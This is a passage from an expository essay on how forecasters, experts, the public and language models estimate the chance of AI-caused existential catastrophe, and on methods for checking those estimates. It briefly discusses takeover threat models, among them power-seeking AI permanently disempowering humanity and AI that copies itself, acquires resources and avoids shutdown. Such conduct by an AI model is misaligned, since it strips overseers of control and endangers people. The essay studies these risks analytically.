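The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and cover only extinction. In the 2023 study, an "existential catastrophe" could also be a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. If an AI system seized power but left a billion people alive in a rich economy, the outcome would meet neither definition, but it would probably count in the survey of AI researchers, whose question included disempowerment. The threshold in the 2026 expert panel's question is the death of one person in ten within five years, which humanity could survive.

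The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The report gives no overall figure, but someone who accepted the panel's median for each scenario, gave rapid progress a one in four chance and treated every other future as slow would get 4%.

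The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. The typical superforecaster gave 70%, the typical expert 62% and the typical member of the public 35%. Superforecasters therefore doubt the extreme outcomes, not harm from AI in general.

A loose definition of catastrophe can make a survey's results seem more alarming than they are. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to the summary in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the experts gave each of 18 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years. But a financial loss above $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and a single bad hurricane can cause a loss that large.

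Well-known individuals disagree even more than the survey groups. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from under 0.01% (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), with the caveat that they do not all refer to the same event. People often become well known in this debate because their views are extreme, so such lists exaggerate the disagreement among specialists.

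Language models agree far more closely than AI researchers do on the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) found that 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the AI researchers ranged from zero to 70%. The models' agreement adds little evidence, because they learned from overlapping texts that probably included the published surveys. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models gave higher figures, but newer ones did not.

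### Whose number to trust

Accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to forecasters' estimates of long-run risk, so it gives little reason to favor one view of AI risk over another. Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's designers, had thought this might happen. He explained in an interview that an exponential curve looks much like a flat line near its start, so people who foresee very different futures can make similar forecasts for the next two years (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

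Debate did not resolve the disagreement either. During the tournament, the superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction fell from 0.5% to 0.38% and the experts' from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank by half in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger was not sure that the arguments caused even this change, since people were also following the news. In some exchanges, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

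In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute organised a more intensive debate, called an adversarial collaboration, among 22 people who disagreed strongly. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a serious danger.

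Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk, not because of anything the sceptics had told them.

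By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics had weighed the scenario for weeks, so they were not treating it as absurd in the sense used here. But a first impression can persist through 80 hours of reading, and the project's results could not show how much of the 0.10% came from one.

The two groups had similar expectations of AI's capabilities. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow and when. The typical concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the typical sceptic expected this by 2450.

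The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people miserable within the next thousand years. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over that period, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times the 0.12% chance they gave for an existential catastrophe by then. They must have thought that extinction or permanent collapse was much less likely than the other bad outcomes, or that most of the danger would come after 2100.

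Their starting assumptions also differed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Someone can hold either assumption without ignoring the evidence, and a few more years of data may not settle which is better.

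### Percentages and odds

The way researchers ask for a probability can change the answer far more than debate does. In a survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, college graduates gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The researchers then went back to people from this survey, showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning (a lifetime chance of about one in 300,000), and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. The median for extinction from any cause fell to one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower than before. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

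The answer changed from 2% to one in 30 million, although nobody had learned anything about AI in between. A 2% chance is between the chances of tossing five and six heads in a row, while one in 30 million is roughly the chance of tossing 25 heads in a row.

The test changed two things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the fall came from the odds format and how much from the examples. In a further survey, the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. These people seem to have meant "extremely unlikely" both times and picked whatever small number the question suggested.

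This weakens the case for taking small percentages at face value. Someone who thinks AI extinction is barely possible may say 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she preferred to be optimistic about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. In a survey, that answer would be recorded as a sign of alarm.

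But the second set of answers isn't a better guide. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which implies about a one in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 78-year period. The answer of one in 15 million is more than a thousand times lower. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, which is a reason to go below one in 13,000, but they also have nuclear weapons. The people who gave that answer probably had not considered what such a low number implies.

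Examples of rare events can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the guess to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. Rodriguez knew enough about stings and lightning to compare them. Nothing on the list of examples resembles extinction by AI, so people have little to compare it with and may only give an estimate of similar size to the numbers on the list.

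As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the test on superforecasters or experts. Both groups would probably have changed their answers less than the public did, because superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities and many of the experts already had settled views. But if the experts' 3% fell by a factor a thousand times smaller than the public's estimate did, it would still drop to about 0.005%. A figure like 20% is less prone to this problem because people are used to percentages of that size.

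Estimates also differ between samples of the public. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, seven times the college graduates' figure.

### An audience before and after a talk

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The event began with a 13-minute talk, followed by a conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections, and then questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after the event.

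Attendees chose among seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down.

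The newcomers' initial estimates were about as high as everyone else's, so the talk was not correcting an earlier dismissal of the danger. Participants also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which removed one of the main reasons for giving a low number.

The study had no comparison group, and the speaker was one of its two authors. A skilled speaker with the opposite view might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates, just as Velikovsky and then his critics each convinced Alexander. To separate the effect of persuasion from that of evidence, researchers could randomly assign people to hear the case for or against first, then let everyone hear both and check whether the two groups reach similar estimates.

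### Arguments for raising a low estimate

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of less than 10% to the AI results that followed, and they also gave the lower estimates of extinction. If they underestimated how likely those results were, they may also have underestimated the probability of extinction.

However, forecasters who underestimate AI's capabilities do not necessarily underestimate the risk of catastrophe. The sceptics of 2023 gave powerful AI by 2100 a 90% chance and still put the risk at 0.12%, so learning that AI can do more than they expected would not by itself refute them. Learning that it is arriving sooner matters more, because society has less time to prepare. Using the 2026 panel's medians, someone who raised the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, and assumed slow progress otherwise, would raise their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe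 from 3.6% to 6.8%. That nearly doubles the estimate, but the increase is far too small to close the gap between the two groups.

Another argument is that the past contains no relevant base rate. Humanity has survived about 300,000 years of asteroids and volcanoes, but it has never shared the planet with machines more capable than itself, so its survival is weak evidence about the danger they pose. The sceptics' observation that the world usually changes slowly has the same weakness, because it comes from a world without such machines.

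The lack of a precedent does not support a high probability either. The concerned group's comparison with humans and large mammals is also a base rate, but it differs importantly from the AI case because people design and test AI systems and decide whether to release them, while large mammals had no such control over humans. Someone with no relevant base rate should be unsure, which weakens the case for 20% as well as the case for 0.12%.

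In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes concluding from years of study that the danger from AI was serious, but not fully believing it at a gut level. The AI systems released in 2022 and 2023 made the danger feel more real, although they were close to what Carlsmith had expected. Carlsmith treats this as a warning sign, because a person who can predict that future evidence will make them more worried should be more worried already.

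A person's probability estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance, but sees a 20% chance that they will live to see powerful AI and then put the risk at 20%. Those futures alone contribute 0.2 × 20%, or 4%, to today's estimate, so 1% is too low. If 1% is right, the chance of their estimate ever reaching 20% can be at most 5%.

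The rule applies only to changes that evidence justifies. People can predict that a frightening film or a persuasive speaker will alarm them, but that is no reason to raise their estimates in advance. Investors' fear of a stock market crash rose after earthquakes, though earthquakes are almost no evidence about share prices. Carlsmith's argument is therefore useful to people who expect to see their later fear as reasonable, but much less so to those who expect to see it as panic.

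### Arguments for leaving it alone

Many people have predicted disaster and been wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but they did not. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated in the journal *Science* that, if the world's population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, but the population that day was a little over eight billion.

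Past failed predictions of doom are good evidence against trusting people who are nearly certain of it, but weaker evidence against small probabilities. If 50 independent predictions of doom had each deserved a 3% chance, there would still be a 22% chance that all of them failed. Past predictions of human extinction must all have failed for anyone to be here to count them. Failed predictions of famine, which is a different danger, are also little evidence about how machines will behave.

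Betting markets suggest a correction in the same direction, since long shots there are usually overpriced. The line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to Kalshi prices would lower the experts' 3% to about 1.4%, which is more than three times the superforecasters' 0.38%. But the line is unreliable at very low prices, and survey respondents don't share the motive of bettors who buy long shots for fun. The bias is a reason to suspect that people assign too high a probability to a named danger, but it doesn't show how much to lower that probability.

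The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the claims behind high estimates lack sufficient support. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate, arguing that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones and that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process. After reviewing a report by Carlsmith, Thorstad put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million.

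Thorstad's demand for evidence is reasonable, but it does not justify such a low probability. If this reasoning had only a one in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and the risk in that case were only 1%, that possibility alone would add one in 100,000 to the overall risk, 50 times the stated estimate. Carlsmith's report also does not depend on runaway self-improvement, so an objection to that idea rules out only one route to disaster.

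The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject attempts to put a probability on AI extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster can base a probability on similar past events, a tested theory or personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction has no similar past events or tested theory to draw on, and that a good record on ordinary questions does not show that someone's judgement is reliable on this one. They would rather governments chose policies that make sense whichever estimate is right.

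Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies to an estimate of 0.12% as much as to one of 20%, so it is not an argument for ignoring the danger. Karger answers that officials already rely on implicit forecasts whenever they decide how seriously to take a risk, and that a written number lets other people see and dispute the assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the numbers cannot support a precise calculation of costs and benefits, but a policy that makes sense at both 0.1% and 20% does not need one. For a very expensive policy, such as stopping AI development for decades, the choice may depend on which number is closer to the truth.

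### Allowing for flawed reasoning

The formula of Ord and colleagues adds the risk if an argument is sound to the risk if it is flawed, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the sceptics' 0.12% has a 10% chance of resting on flawed reasoning, and the risk in that case is 5%. The corrected estimate is

0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.608%

or about five times the original. Now suppose the concerned group's 20% has a 50% chance of resting on flawed reasoning, and the risk in that case is 0.1%. The corrected estimate is

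0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 10.05%

or about half the original. Before the correction the estimates were about 170 times apart, and afterwards they are about 17 times apart.

Only the 0.12% and the 20% come from the study. The other four inputs are guesses, and the results depend heavily on them. The table shows the sceptics' estimate corrected using other guesses.

| Chance that the reasoning is flawed | Risk if flawed: 0.5% | Risk if flawed: 5% | Risk if flawed: 20% |
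|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 0.32% |
| 10% | 0.16% | 0.61% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 0.23% | 1.6% | 6.1% |

A sceptic who would still think the danger small without their main argument can leave the estimate almost unchanged, but one who has relied on a single argument and would be frightened if it failed should raise it.

The concerned group's 20% is harder to reduce. A 90% chance of flawed reasoning lowers it only to about 2.1%, and lowering it to 0.6% takes a 97% chance. This is a result of the arithmetic and not evidence of danger, because a weighted average of a large number and a small one stays close to the large one unless the small one has nearly all the weight. Anyone could exploit this by starting with an extreme claim, so the 20% needs its own support before the formula is worth applying.

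The correction can also count the same doubt twice. A forecaster who has already raised an estimate to 0.12% to allow for being wrong should not raise it again for the same reason. Many of the sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", so some of them may already have made this allowance.

### Checking an estimate

These problems suggest some simple checks, which people on both sides could use before relying on a number.

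Forecasters can give the estimate in two formats. Someone who says 1% can restate it as "1 in 100" and ask whether they think the event is more likely than seven heads in a row, which has a 1 in 128 chance. Someone who says 1 in 30 million can compare the event with 25 heads in a row, which is about as likely, and raise the number if an AI catastrophe would surprise them less. If the two formats give answers that differ by a factor of a thousand, neither is very reliable yet.

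Forecasters can also break the scenario into steps, as Carlsmith did in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened by 2070.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
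| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive but unsafe | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A reader who disagrees with the 5% estimate can now say which step is wrong. But small errors multiply. Raising each of the first five probabilities by a fifth gives about 13%, and lowering each by a fifth gives about 1.7%. A chain also covers only one route to disaster, and a list of steps can make any outcome look unlikely. Listing other routes, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, helps, but naming many routes tends to push the total too high. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

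People who reject a scenario can write down their reasons so that others can examine them. Some of the sceptics gave such a reason, that killing every human would be hard even for a very capable AI. Calling the scenario "science fiction" describes only how it sounds. One way to test a reason is to ask whether it would also have ruled out something that has since happened. For example, "no machine has ever done this" would have ruled out AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. People with high estimates can do the same for the outcomes they reject, since "we will muddle through" can sound as naive to them as extinction sounds outlandish to others.

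Finally, forecasters can name near-term events that would change their estimates. In the 2023 study, one of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned participants would worry less if it did not happen. Learning the answer would on average close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups, but each group could see what the other would accept as evidence.

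A forecaster who would raise an estimate if an event happened must lower it if the event does not happen, and vice versa. In the institute's example, a participant starts at 25% and names an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. A forecaster whose average differs from the starting estimate already expects to change their mind, and should do so before the event.
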